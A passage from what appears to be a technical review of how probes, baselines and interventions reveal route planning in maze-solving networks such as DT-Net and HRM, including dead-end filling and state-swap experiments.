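A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The larger probe was therefore hardly better at finding parts of speech but much better at memorising. Reducing its hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 points and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points.

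A control for mazes could assign each square a random direction that stays the same in every maze. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a similar control for positions in a language model's written reasoning. It also uses a stricter control that shuffles the real labels among examples at the same position. Shuffling each square's labels across mazes would preserve how often the square is on the route but break the link between the label and the particular maze. A probe that relied only on central squares often being on the route would do equally well with real and shuffled labels.

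Pimentel and colleagues object that the best model for a control task is a pure memoriser. This is a serious limitation for mazes, where the main worry is that the probe searches for the path itself, because a probe that memorises random labels poorly might still trace corridors well. A better control might be to train the probe to decode a route that the network has no reason to compute, such as the one between two fixed corners. If the probe decodes that route as easily as the agent's own, it is probably solving mazes itself.

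Restricting the probe's input to the activations at one square also helps. A linear probe can't follow a corridor from that input, so if it decodes the right direction, the network must have brought that information to the square.

Some studies use larger decoders instead. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), Arghal, Chen and colleagues had the language model GPT-OSS-20B walk through grid mazes one move at a time. They trained small transformers to decode its next ten moves from the hidden vectors at three tokens. The decoders predict all ten moves at once, so a later prediction can't simply continue an earlier one.

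The two-layer decoder predicted the next move correctly in 41.5% of cases before the model wrote out its reasoning and in 66.5% of cases after. It decoded longer sequences better before the reasoning than after it, but even then it got the first five moves right in only 7.3% of cases. This pattern is consistent with the model having to output only the next move. Arghal and colleagues argue that their decoders do not solve the mazes themselves, because a four-layer decoder was not consistently better than a two-layer one.

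The only reported baseline for these decoders is random guessing, which gets five moves right about 0.1% of the time. A decoder could easily beat that by learning that moves tend to repeat, or by using the rough positions of the agent and the goal, which other probes in the same study found in the hidden vectors. Without a comparison to the same decoder trained on the raw grid, 7.3% accuracy is weak evidence for a stored plan.

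*Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development* (Lam-Muir, 2026) shows how much the choice of baseline can matter. A probe was 5.6% accurate at predicting answers that a small recurrent transformer was not yet getting right. That is more than twice the 2.5% expected by chance, which is also what an untrained network gave. But a baseline based only on each answer's frequency reached 4.8%, so the probe beat it by less than one percentage point.

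Sometimes the input already contains most of the plan. *A mechanistic theory of planning in prefrontal cortex* proposes a network that receives information about rewards at future times and places. A reviewer objected that these inputs may already provide most of the planning, so that the network only processes a sequence of actions it has been given. Probing the inputs would show how much of the route can be decoded before the network does any computation.

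### A future that the present determines

In a game without chance, a deterministic agent's current state determines its later moves. A sufficiently powerful probe could therefore work out the route by simulating the agent and the game. A linear probe with 160 parameters cannot do this, so its success is better evidence that the route is already encoded in the agent's activations.

However, even a weak probe can predict an agent's moves from its habits. Equally good routes help to test for this. In a maze without loops, a competent agent's future path is the same as the solution, so a probe's accuracy can't show which of the two it decodes. Suppose instead that a maze has two equally short routes around an obstacle, and the agent takes each half the time. A probe that decodes only which routes are shortest would predict the agent's choice correctly half the time. A probe that does much better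 must have some information about that choice.

The route information a probe finds in the hidden state could still reflect a habit, such as always going left when the goal is above. A stricter test compares runs in which the agent reaches the same board in different ways and so has different hidden states. A baseline probe on the board has to make the same prediction for each run. If the agent then takes different routes and a probe on the hidden state predicts which one, the information behind that prediction comes from the agent's memory.

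*Neuroevolution of a Recurrent Neural Network for Spatial and Working Memory* (2021) describes an experiment close to this test. A simulated robot had to remember which paths through a maze it had already taken and choose the next. While it was still in the first corridor, its network's activity predicted which of four paths it would take, well above chance. The corridor is the same for all four paths, so its layout can't explain the prediction, but memory of earlier trips might. If the robot tends to take the paths in a fixed order, the last path is enough to predict the next one.

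### Arrows that join up

A convolutional network applies the same weights at every square. If those weights implement something like the wavefront algorithm, every square gets a direction towards the goal. A probe would then decode an arrow at each square, and the arrows would form a connected route from the agent to the goal, because each arrow points to a square that is closer to the goal and has its own arrow.

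Mini and colleagues drew arrow fields for their maze network by placing the agent on each open square, running the network once per square, and drawing an arrow in the direction it favoured. Following the arrows gives a path through the maze. But each arrow comes from a separate run, so the path isn't evidence that any single hidden state contained the whole path.

Squares off the route help distinguish a field of directions from a plan. In a field, even a dead end that the agent will never enter has arrows pointing back out. The probes of Bush and colleagues can't predict the label "never" correctly from a local direction towards the goal alone. Changing where the agent starts is another test, because a planned route has to change too, while a field that spreads from the goal stays the same.

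A network could also run waves from both ends. In a maze without loops, a square's distances from the start and the goal add up to the route's length L if the square is on the route, and to L + 2k if it is k steps off the route. If the route is 20 steps long, a square three steps off it has a sum of 26. The two distances together therefore mark the route, but a linear probe that receives only these two numbers couldn't identify it reliably, because L differs from maze to maze and a fixed threshold would often be wrong.

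Local computation with shared weights doesn't rule out planning either. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* finds that a Sokoban network builds its plans this way, using convolutional weights.

### A training target that asks for the future

An agent that outputs only moves when it runs may also have been trained to make predictions about the future. Its hidden state then has to support those predictions, much as a path-output network's hidden state has to support the path map.

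Jude and Hennig (2020), in *Hippocampal representations emerge when training recurrent neural networks*, trained a recurrent network to predict sensory input in a maze. At decision points, its activity swept ahead along the path it would later take to the reward. This resembles recordings from rats and mice, but some information about what lies ahead is to be expected in a network trained to make predictions.

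The natural control is to train the same network without the extra target. *Chameleon* (2026), a study of robots that manipulate objects, tests the effect of an auxiliary training objective that uses labels for future control, such as which object the robot will reach for. A decoder could predict those labels earlier with this objective than without it, by 17 time steps in one comparison and 10 in another. The labels could therefore be decoded early largely because of the training target.

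Bush and colleagues' agent has no target of this kind. It estimates future reward, but the estimate is a single number and doesn't specify any squares.

### A route that has no effect

Networks often encode properties that their task does not require. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Some saw only past-tense sentences, so tense could not help them, while others saw the same number of sentences in mixed tenses. In one type of network, probes decoded tense with 82.8% accuracy after past-tense training and 82.9% after mixed training, compared with 50% for guessing.

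Much of this information came from the ready-made word vectors given to the networks. When the networks learned their own instead, accuracy fell to about 63% in both groups, still above chance. In an artificial version of the task, Ravichander and colleagues inserted an irrelevant letter into half of the strings at random, and probes could detect this too. Smaller networks retained less of the irrelevant information.

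These results only partly apply to routes. Tense and letters are already in the input, so a network can keep them just by not discarding them. A route through a maze takes many steps to compute, so a network is unlikely to end up with one by accident. But the route could still be a by-product of computing the next move, in which case the moves might depend on some other part of the hidden state.

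In language models, a probe can predict a later output from a hidden state that has almost no effect on that output. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) had models complete rhyming couplets and trained probes on the hidden state at the line break, before the second line began. The probes predicted the coming rhyme well in the largest models of all three families tested. Ma and Rui then replaced this hidden state with one from a couplet with a different rhyme. This switched up to 63% of second lines to the new rhyme in Gemma-3-27B but almost none in the other models, because those models relied on the hidden state at the rhyming word itself.

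Training the same network twice can also give different results. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) trained five agents on one task, changing only the random seed. Changing the decoded information in their hidden states produced the predicted action in 4% to 47% of cases, while random changes of the same size did so in 4% to 7%. Three agents clearly exceeded the random level and two did not. An intervention on one trained agent therefore doesn't establish that others use the same information.

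### Why memory can reward a stored plan

A single-move output doesn't require the network to compute a whole route, but training may still favour doing so because the hidden state persists from move to move. Suppose a signal has to travel from the goal to an agent 30 squares away. If the agent starts again after every move, signals have to cross 30 squares, then 29, and so on, for a total of 465, whereas an agent that keeps the result in its hidden state needs a signal to cross only the first 30.

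The DRC also does little computation before each move. Bush and colleagues' agent has three layers and runs three ticks per time step, so convolutions alone can move information about nine squares per step. Tracing a 30-square route this way takes at least four steps, so an agent that discarded its partial results after each move could not finish tracing it.

Training can reward such storage because later errors affect earlier computation. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, work this out for transformers. Let θᵢ be the weights as used at step i, and ℓⱼ the loss at step j. Training adjusts the shared weights by the sum

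$$\nabla_\theta \ell = \sum_i \sum_{j \ge i} \nabla_{\theta_i} \ell_j$$

The terms with j = i improve each step's own output, while those with j > i improve what an earlier step passes to a later one. An agent with memory has the same kind of terms if its training backpropagates through the hidden state across moves.

Wu and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a hidden state may predict the future. In "pre-caching", the network computes something now because it will be useful later. In "breadcrumbs", the network computes something because it is useful now, and it happens to be useful later too. To distinguish the two, they used "myopic training", which removes the gradient terms through which the loss at a later position j would affect what the network learns to compute at position i.

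The first test used an artificial task. At each position the network receives a random number x and a switch. If the switch is off, the answer is x. If it is on, the answer is the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten positions. Computing sin(10x) at its own position doesn't help with the answer there, but it makes later answers much easier. With the switch on 30% of the time, ordinary training reached a loss of 0.003 and myopic training only 1.03, compared with 1.26 for always answering zero. Probes confirmed that the ordinary network computed the sine in advance.

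On natural text, small models such as GPT-2 lost little from myopic training, which suggests the breadcrumbs explanation. Pre-caching became more important in larger models. Whether a network pre-caches therefore depends on the task and the network.

The same comparison could be made for a Sokoban agent by training it without passing gradients between moves and then probing it for the route. If the route were as easy to decode as in the ordinary agent, it would probably be a by-product of choosing the current move. If the route could no longer be decoded and the agent played worse, that would suggest that the ordinary agent stores the route for later use.

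However, a network can save computation without storing a route. In a fixed maze, a map of distances from the goal stays correct wherever the agent goes, and storing it saves just as much computation as storing a route. In Sokoban, every push changes the board, so such a map can go out of date, and a sequence of intended pushes may be more useful to keep.

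## Watching the answer form in networks that output the path

A path-output network must have the path in its final hidden state, but its task puts few constraints on the earlier states. The simplest way to study those states is to apply the output head after every iteration and look at the resulting maps. This requires no probe or extra training. Researchers usually plot each pixel's probability of being on the path, or the difference between its two logits, so that uncertain predictions look different from confident ones.

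The dissertation *Deep Thinking Systems* (Schwarzschild, 2023) shows such a series for a network from *Can You Learn an Algorithm?* that was trained to solve small mazes in six iterations. The images plot the network's confidence that each pixel belongs to the optimal path. Schwarzschild presents them as a sign that the network works through the maze in sequence.

An early map that shows two possible routes may only mean that the network has not yet ruled out a side branch, not that it is comparing two plans. The mazes have no loops, so only one route can connect the start and the goal, and the other must end in a dead end or cross a wall. Changes to a map that was already correct also need not mean that the network is reconsidering its answer. The loss for these networks scored the map only after a fixed number of iterations, so training did not penalize changes to a correct map after that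 point.

### Larger mazes and longer runs

Bansal and colleagues followed the output for much longer. They trained networks on 9×9 mazes with at most 30 iterations and tested them on 13×13 mazes. They did this with and without recall (access to the maze image at every iteration) and the progressive loss (which also scores the map after a random number of iterations).

| Network | Best accuracy on 13×13 mazes | Iteration with best accuracy | With more iterations |
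|---|---|---|---|
| No recall, ordinary loss | 85.6% | 40 | Accuracy declines |
| No recall, progressive loss | 86.1% | 38 | Accuracy declines |
| Recall, ordinary loss | 99.9% | 94 | Accuracy stays level |
| Recall, progressive loss | 99.9% | 70 | Accuracy stays level |

The decline is the overthinking that recall was meant to prevent. When a network overthinks, its last map can be worse than an earlier one, so a single map can be misleading and readers need to look at the whole series.

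On 59×59 mazes, the networks with both changes did best after about 984 iterations, more than 30 times the training maximum. Bansal and colleagues also show an 801×801 maze that a network solved in a run of 20,000 iterations, equivalent to about 100,000 layers. A network trained only on 9×9 mazes can hardly do this by remembering typical routes. It must be repeating some procedure that works on mazes of any size, so it is reasonable to look for a known algorithm in the images.

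The network also keeps adjusting the route in its hidden state to fit the maze image after it has found the answer. Bansal and colleagues let networks work on one maze for 50 iterations, then replaced the hidden state with one from 50 iterations on a different maze, so that each network held a finished route for the wrong maze. Networks with recall, trained with the progressive loss, still solved the original maze every time, in 29 iterations on average, compared with 22 in a normal run. When the researchers instead moved the end of the maze two steps closer to the start, networks with recall corrected the path within a few iterations.

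### Dead-end filling

In February 2023 a researcher at FAR AI, an AI safety research organisation, trained the network of Bansal and colleagues on 9×9 mazes and ran it on a 33×33 maze. The researcher plotted the difference between the two logits after each of 40 iterations and inferred roughly this procedure from the images:

1. Find the clear dead ends, which are corridor squares with walls on three sides, and give them a negative value ("off the path"). Give the start and the goal a positive value.
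2. At each iteration, spread these values along the corridors.
3. At a junction, wait until all branches but one have a value. If those values are all negative, the junction becomes negative. If one of them is positive, the junction becomes positive.

The researcher later found that this closely resembles dead-end filling, the textbook method of repeatedly deleting every dead end except the start and the goal. The small maze below compares the two. S is the start, G is the goal, and lines join neighbouring squares with no wall between them.

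```
        f       h
        |       |
        e       g - i - j
        |       |
S - a - b - c - d - G
```

| Step | Textbook method deletes | New negative squares | New positive squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | f, h, j | S, G |
| 1 | f, h, j | e, i | a |
| 2 | e, i | g | b |
| 3 | g | | c, d |

The last two columns follow the FAR AI account. Square g is a junction, so it gets no value at step 1, when only h has one. At step 2 both h and i are negative, and g becomes negative too. Square d already has a positive neighbour, G, but it gets no value until g has one. After step 3 both methods leave the same route, S–a–b–c–d–G.

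The textbook method works because every square off the route belongs to a side branch, and a side branch without loops always has an outermost square with just one neighbour. Each square on the route between S and G keeps its two neighbours on the route, so the method never deletes it. Neither method ever follows a candidate route from one end to the other.

The FAR AI account is only a sketch. For example, if positive values reach a junction from two sides, the third branch must be off the route, but the rules as written would let positive values spread into it. The account also rests on one researcher's reading of the images from one test maze.

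Schwarzschild looked at the output after every iteration and also concluded that the maze networks seem to run something very similar to dead-end filling. In *Understanding mesa optimization using toy models*, Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues describe a recurrent convolutional network that seems to discard squares with one remaining neighbour at each step. Neither work reports a measurement of how well the network matches the algorithm.

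Measuring that match on ordinary test mazes would not help much either, since every correct method ends with the same map. Finding out which method a network uses requires comparing the order in which it settles the squares with the order each method would follow, or testing it on mazes where the methods produce different answers.

### Mazes with loops and open starts

In *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024) tested the released DT-Net and PI-Net on new kinds of mazes. PI-Net is the same size as DT-Net and searches for a hidden state that another iteration would leave unchanged. Both had been trained on 9×9 mazes without loops, in which the start was always at a dead end. The new mazes were larger, had a start with several open neighbours, or contained loops.

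They added loops by opening each remaining wall with a probability p, called percolation. A 9×9 maze has 25 points and 40 possible links between neighbouring points. A maze without loops uses 24 of those links, leaving 16 walls that can be opened. At p = 0.1, an average of 1.6 walls open, each creating a loop, and about 19% of mazes have no loops. An answer counted as correct if it was a valid shortest path.

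| Change to the test mazes | DT-Net | PI-Net | Textbook dead-end filling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger, up to 99×99 | Solves all of them with 3,000 iterations | Gets worse above 59×59 | Solves them |
| Start with several neighbours (9×9) | Accuracy falls from 100% to 72% | Accuracy falls from 100% to 94% | Solves them |
| Loops | Accuracy falls rapidly and loops stay in the map | Similar fall, with parts of the path or loops missing | Leaves loops in the map |

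The small maze shows why dead-end filling fails on loops. If the wall between i and G were open, d, g, i and G would form a loop. The method would still delete f, h, j and e, but g would keep two neighbours, d and i, and i would keep g and G, so neither would become a dead end. The final map would contain the correct route plus the detour through g and i, whereas breadth-first search would return only the shortest route. DT-Net leaves loops in its maps in the same way, and running it for more than 30 iterations does not remove them.

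Knutson and colleagues then compared DT-Net's final maps with those of dead-end filling on 143,000 mazes of different sizes and percolation values. The maps matched on 98.8% of the mazes, including some that both methods got wrong. Matches on mazes without loops are weak evidence that DT-Net fills dead ends, since any correct solver would produce the same map. The shared errors are much stronger evidence, because a network that searched for the shortest path should not leave loops in its answer. DT-Net seems to have learned to remove dead ends, which gives the same answers as finding the shortest path on its training mazes but not on mazes with loops.

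The results for open starts don't fit this explanation. Dead-end filling never deletes the start, however many neighbours it has, yet DT-Net failed on 28% of these 9×9 mazes. Its accuracy fell further as the number of neighbours rose. The mistakes were often in or next to the start cell, although sometimes large parts of the path were missing.

One possible explanation comes from the FAR AI version. If the start is a dead end, its only neighbour must be on the route, so the network can safely spread a positive value to that neighbour. If the start has three neighbours, the same rule also marks the beginning of two wrong branches. This would produce errors near the start, but it can't be the full explanation. Knutson and colleagues describe the dead-end constraint only for the start, so DT-Net presumably learned to handle goals with several neighbours. Swapping the start and goal colours in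 the failed mazes would test this. The correct map would stay the same, so if DT-Net then solved the mazes, it must treat the start and goal differently.

Knutson and colleagues also trained new networks with the DT-Net design on 9×9 mazes that included loops. Raising the percolation from 0 to 0.01, which puts loops in about 15% of the training mazes, greatly improved accuracy across their test mazes. However, the networks got worse at extrapolating to larger mazes, and their maps no longer clearly matched any known algorithm. These networks have the same architecture and output format as the original DT-Net, so neither forces a network to fill dead ends, and the choice of training mazes also matters.

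### The order in which squares settle

The task requires the complete path at the end but doesn't specify which squares the network should settle first, so the order reveals something about the network. In the small maze, dead-end filling settles the outermost squares of the side branches first, and the complete route appears only at the last step. Breadth-first search would first reach the goal, then trace the route back through d, c, b and a.

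If DT-Net fills dead ends, its hidden state need not contain a complete route before the answer is finished. Dead-end filling also isn't planning in Bush and colleagues' sense, because it doesn't form or evaluate plans. It produces a route by eliminating everything else, and the network never compares that route with others or uses it to choose a move. A probe would still decode the full path from DT-Net's final state.

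Timing could provide further evidence. The textbook method needs as many rounds as the longest side branch has steps, however long the route is, while a search that spreads from the start needs at least as many steps as the route has. Mazes with long routes and very short side branches would distinguish the two. These mazes would be less useful for testing the FAR AI version, in which positive values also have to travel along the route.

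In *NeuralSolver* (2024), the network outputs moves instead of drawing a path, but its hidden-state changes also begin at dead ends and finish on the route.

The images show when the output changes but not what caused the change. *Interaction Locality in Hierarchical Recursive Reasoning* (2026), a study of HRM and a related model, similarly notes that its own step-by-step decodings show which part of the run to study but not which positions influence later updates. Zhou and colleagues' freezing test on DT-Net showed that a pixel that looks settled may still affect the rest of the computation.

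The hidden state can keep changing after the output map has stopped changing, because the output head can turn different hidden states into the same map. Bansal and colleagues describe their networks as converging to a fixed point, a hidden state that further iterations leave unchanged. Knutson and colleagues checked this on 100 mazes of each size, using iterations 3,001 to 3,400. On 9×9 mazes, DT-Net reached a fixed point in only 15 cases and alternated between two hidden states in 79. On 39×39 mazes, it alternated in all 100. DT-Net still solved these mazes, and Knutson and colleagues found no connection between this behaviour and accuracy.

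### How the loss shapes the images

The decoded maps also depend on which iterations were scored during training. If only one was scored, as in the networks of Schwarzschild and colleagues, the output head was never trained to decode the hidden states from earlier iterations. A map decoded from one of those states could therefore miss a route that the state contains in another form.

A loss applied after random iterations trains the head on earlier states too, and it rewards the network for outputting its best guess at each of them. Suppose that the information available at a pixel by some iteration leaves a probability p that the pixel is on the path. If the network outputs a probability q, the expected cross-entropy is

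$$-p\ln q-(1-p)\ln(1-q)$$

The expected loss is lowest when q, the network's predicted probability that a pixel is on the path, equals the actual probability p. The difference between the "on" and "off" logits is then ln(p/(1−p)). For a pixel with a 20% chance of being on the path, this is about −1.4. The final labelling would count the pixel as off the path, although the network still gives it a 20% chance of being on it. As more information arrives, the difference should rise for pixels on the route and fall for the others.

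This affects how much we can infer from the FAR AI images. The start and the goal are always on the path, and any other dead end never is. A network can identify these squares from their immediate surroundings, without solving the maze. Any network that learned to give its best early guess would therefore mark them first, whatever method it used for the rest. This makes the first step of the inferred procedure weak evidence for dead-end filling. The way values move through junctions is better evidence, and the loops that DT-Net leaves in its final maps are better still, because they don't depend on how the head reads early states.

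The FAR AI researcher argued that scoring at random iterations would also lead the network to an algorithm that takes as few iterations as possible. In Bansal and colleagues' results, this effect is small for networks with recall. Those trained with the progressive loss needed an average of 22.1 iterations to solve a 13×13 maze, and those trained without it needed 23.5. The small difference is not surprising, given how little weight the progressive loss has in training. The difference was much larger in networks without recall, which needed 16.9 iterations with the progressive loss and 27.7 without it.

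Stronger pressure to finish quickly may damage the procedure. In a preliminary experiment, Bansal and colleagues penalised long runs by giving the loss more weight at later iterations. The resulting networks solved over 99% of the training mazes and 93.8% of 33×33 mazes. They solved none of the 59×59 mazes, while the networks with recall and the progressive loss solved 97%.

Besides scoring a random iteration, the progressive loss stops gradients from reaching the iterations before its random starting point. Zhou and colleagues separated the two effects in their looped transformers, on the same 32-step task. With random scoring and full gradients, all three networks reached 100% accuracy at loop 32 and still had 97.9% at loop 64. With the gradients also cut off, two of the three networks never got above 60%, and the third reached 100% but fell to 27% by loop 96. At least in this task, random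 scoring kept the answer stable and cutting off the gradients did not help. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) similarly found that recurrent transformers still overthink, but varying the number of iterations in training makes the problem less severe.

HRM is trained with a loss on every round, but its maps show few intermediate stages of the answer forming. When HRM solves a maze, it nearly always finds the solution very early in the run, according to *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026).

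## Probes and interventions in networks that output the path

HRM's output maps show few intermediate stages, so they reveal little about how the network finds a route. Rodrigues and Kang instead used probes and interventions to examine the hidden states of the released model. They ran it for all 16 rounds on Maze-Hard, the set of 30×30 mazes that came with HRM.

### HRM's two hidden states

For each of the 900 cells, HRM keeps two vectors of 512 numbers, a low-level state z_L and a high-level state z_H. Each has its own four-layer transformer module, f_L or f_H. With x for the encoded maze, the updates are

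$$z_L \leftarrow f_L(z_L,\; z_H + x), \qquad z_H \leftarrow f_H(z_H,\; z_L)$$

In one round, or segment, the network performs two low-level updates and one high-level update, then repeats all three. The output head then turns the high-level state into a label for each cell, and the next segment continues from the low-level and high-level states.

The loss compares these labels with the correct path after every segment. In *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, the error signal passes back from the head through only the last high-level update and the last low-level update. Training therefore favors high-level states from which the head can decode the path, and low-level states that one more high-level update can turn into a path. Because the head is linear and takes only the high-level state as input, the output format guarantees a linearly decodable path only in that state.

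*Latent Reasoning in TRMs is Secretly a Policy Improvement Operator* (2025) argues that this asymmetry pushes the high-level state towards valid answers and leaves the low-level state as a scratchpad. Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) took the same view in *Less is More*, which introduced the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), a smaller relative of HRM that uses one two-layer network for both kinds of update. On this view, the high-level state is the current solution in encoded form, and the low-level state doesn't directly correspond to a solution. The evidence was a Sudoku example, but probes can test whether the same holds for mazes.

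### What the probes found

Rodrigues and Kang trained linear probes on 128 cells from each of 800 mazes and tested them on 128 cells from each of 200 other mazes. One probe predicts whether a cell lies on the correct path. Others take the whole grid and predict whether HRM's output is a valid path, or whether it connects start and goal. The table gives their accuracy after the first and the last segment. The final column is an estimate of the accuracy of always giving the most common answer, a baseline that Rodrigues and Kang don't report.

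| What the probe predicts | High-level state | Low-level state | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cell is on the correct path | 98.2% → 98.8% | 95.7% → 98.9% | about 87% |
| The output is a valid path | 84.6% → 95.7% | 68.3% → 92.1% | about 75% → 92% |
| The output connects start and goal | 78.6% → 94.5% | 61.2% → 92.3% | at least 92% at the end |

The estimate for single cells comes from the length of the paths. Maze-Hard includes only mazes whose shortest path is about 110 steps or longer. A path of 110 to 130 cells covers 12% to 14% of the grid, so a probe that always answered "off the path" would be right about 87% of the time, if the sampled cells are typical. Knowing what the cell contains would hardly improve the probe's accuracy, because most open cells are also off the path unless walls fill more than about three quarters of the grid.

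The high-level probe makes far fewer errors than this baseline, but the output format guarantees that result. It doesn't guarantee that the path can be read from the low-level state, yet by the last segment a linear probe does so as accurately as from the high-level state. Describing the low-level state as something other than a solution therefore doesn't fit mazes. It fits Sudoku better, where a probe after the first segment identified a cell's digit with 98.5% accuracy from the high-level state and only 63.6% from the low-level one.

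HRM's low-level module could be copying the path from the high-level state. Each low-level update receives the high-level state as an input, and even the first segment includes a high-level update before its last two low-level ones. A probe on the low-level state before the first high-level update would show whether the path can appear there independently.

HRM's final output is a valid path in 92.4% of the 1,000 test mazes, so a whole-grid probe that always answered "valid" would score 92.4%. The low-level probe does no better, and the high-level probe scores only about three points higher. The results for connectivity are similar, because every valid path connects start and goal. After the first segment, the high-level probe beats the estimated baseline by about nine points. This is better evidence that the state encodes a property of the whole route, even though the output format doesn't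 require it to.

Probes for distance would provide more evidence about HRM's method, because breadth-first search computes distances and some other methods do not. Rodrigues and Kang trained probes for the distance to the start and to the goal, but marked the scores as unreliable. Their probes for whether a cell is within five steps of the start or goal were about 98% accurate. In an unbranched corridor, only 11 cells lie that close, or 1.2% of the grid, so always answering "no" would be about as accurate.

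### Which path the probe predicts

The path-membership probe's target is the correct path in the dataset, not the path that HRM draws. For a maze with one solution, the two differ only when HRM makes a mistake. But Maze-Hard mazes contain loops, and according to *Tiny Recursive Message Passing* (2026), one maze can have between 10⁴ and 10¹⁰ equally short paths, of which the dataset labels only one. *Energy-Based Reasoners* (2026) shows that breadth-first search reproduces the labels exactly if it breaks ties in the order down, left, right, up.

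HRM can therefore solve a maze with a path that differs from the label. *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026) reports that the HRM checkpoint matches the labelled path exactly in only 16.7% of test mazes, far below the 75% that Jolicoeur-Martineau cites as the earlier best result. This low figure is compatible with 98.8% probe accuracy. A route that turns a corner in an open 2×2 block can go right and then down, or down and then right, and the two versions have the same length but differ in two cells. At 98.8% accuracy, about 11 cells per maze are wrong, which five or six such corners would produce.

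Some of the probe's apparent errors may therefore be correct readings of a different route. Using HRM's own output as the target would remove this problem. It would also make the high-level probe pointless, because the head is already a linear decoder that reproduces that output exactly. The low-level probe would still be informative with that target. Using mazes with exactly one shortest path, as in *Tiny Recursive Message Passing*, would also avoid the problem.

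A network can also learn an arbitrary convention from the labels. TRM matches the labelled path in about 84% of mazes, which is possible only if it has learned something close to the tie-breaking rule. *Probabilistic Tiny Recursive Model* (2026) points out that scoring outputs by whether they match the labels can count correct ones as wrong, so it also scores its Maze-Hard runs by whether the path is valid.

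*Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) reports that TRM's training code rotated and mirrored each maze together with its path, which made the labels inconsistent because a rotated path no longer follows the tie-breaking rule. Training on these labels reduced accuracy from 84.6% to 11.7%, while recomputing the path for every rotated maze raised it to 94.5%. The route in such a network's hidden state therefore depends on the labels as well as the maze.

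### Removing the direction that a probe reads

Rodrigues and Kang next tested whether HRM uses the directions that their probes found. With w for a probe's weights, scaled to length 1, they changed each state to

$$z \leftarrow z - (z\cdot w)\,w$$

This intervention removes everything the probe reads and leaves the rest of the state unchanged. It had almost no effect on HRM's paths, and no more than removing a random direction did. Rodrigues and Kang conclude that a network does not necessarily use the information a probe can read from it.

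That conclusion does not fully apply to the path in the final high-level state. This state is the head's only input, so the output must depend on the path information in it. Deleting one direction failed to remove that information.

Suppose two numbers at each cell encode the path, with (1, 1) on the path and (−1, −1) off it. A probe that reads only the first number has weights (1, 0) and is always right. Removing the probe's direction sets the first number to zero, which leaves (0, 1) on the path and (0, −1) off it. A head that adds the two numbers still gets a positive sum on the path and a negative sum off it, so the output doesn't change. A cell with 512 numbers can hold much more redundancy.

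The probes themselves suggest that HRM stores the path redundantly. Rodrigues and Kang trained the path-membership probe with five random seeds and compared the resulting directions by their cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. For the high-level state the average cosine was 0.77. Removing one of two such directions leaves the other with

$$\sqrt{1-0.77^2} \approx 0.64$$

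of its length. If the remaining part also differs between cells on and off the path, another probe can still read the path, and so can the head.

HRM's linear head chooses between "path" and "free" by a single weighted sum. Deleting the direction of those weights from the final state would set the sum to zero at every open cell, so the path would have to disappear from the output. That result would follow from the architecture and would not show how HRM solves mazes. If the direction were deleted earlier, later updates could restore the path from the other state and the maze.

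Rodrigues and Kang also tried a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents a hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. They encoded HRM's state, set 50 features to zero, decoded the result and let HRM continue. Zeroing the 50 most active features lowered the share of valid paths by 2.99 percentage points, and zeroing 50 random ones lowered it by 3.35. The gap between these two drops could easily be due to chance. Rodrigues and Kang take these results as evidence that HRM's computation is spread across its state.

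Encoding and decoding lose some information even if no feature is removed, and this loss alone could produce both drops. In the dictionary that was checked, 1,799 of 2,048 features were active less than 0.1% of the time or never, so a random set of 50 might contain only about six that matter. Running the autoencoder without removing any features would show how much damage it does by itself.

### Zeroing and swapping whole states

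Changing a whole state had much larger effects. Rodrigues and Kang replaced a state with zeros, swapped in the state from a different maze at the same step, or stopped updating it. The table shows the resulting change in the share of valid paths, in percentage points. Without intervention, 92.0% to 93.5% of paths were valid, depending on the set of mazes.

| Intervention | High-level state | Low-level state |
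|---|---|---|
| Zeros at every step | −32.5 | −8.5 |
| Zeros at one step | −38.5 at the last step | never worse than −4.5 |
| Another maze's state | −0.8 at step 4, −26 at the last step | −43 to −56 |
| No updates from step 4 onward | +0.7 | +0.1 |

Per-cell accuracy would have hidden most of these effects, because one missing cell can break a route while barely changing the score. Setting the high-level state to zero at every step lowered per-cell accuracy by only 0.8 points, since most cells are walls or open cells off the path, and HRM still labels those correctly.

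The output depends on the high-level state because the head reads nothing else. Even so, a surprising 55% of the outputs were still valid paths after the high-level state was zeroed at the last step. If the head had read a state of zeros, it would have given every cell the same label and drawn no path, so HRM must have run at least one more high-level update after the zeroing and rebuilt the route from the low-level state and the maze. In a normal run, a single segment from the starting state produces a valid path in only 24.7% of mazes. The low-level state therefore probably holds information that makes the route easier to rebuild, though the output format doesn't guarantee that it will.

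Rodrigues and Kang argue that the low-level state carries the intermediate path, because swapping in the state from another maze does so much damage. But probes can also read every wall from this state with 100% accuracy, so the swap replaces the layout too and leaves HRM with two contradictory mazes. That conflict would explain the damage, and also why replacing the state with zeros does little harm, since zeros don't describe a conflicting maze.

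A more specific test would swap states between copies of a maze that differ only in their goals, then check whether the output follows the route to the other goal. Zhou and colleagues ran a similar test on their looped transformers, which simulate simple state machines. They replaced one hidden vector with the vector from a different input, having computed in advance what the network should then output. In each of ten networks, the output matched the prediction exactly for 24 further steps in all 237 test cases. For HRM's mazes, Rodrigues and Kang report how often the path breaks, but not whether it becomes the other maze's path.

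HRM also recovers less well than DT-Net. When Bansal and colleagues gave DT-Net the hidden state from another maze, the versions with recall and the progressive loss always found the right path again. In HRM, swapping the low-level state at step 4 spoiled 43% of outputs, even though the network receives the maze at every low-level update and had 11 segments left to run. HRM isn't trained to recover from another maze's state, but neither is DT-Net, so this can't be the whole explanation.

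### How early the route appears

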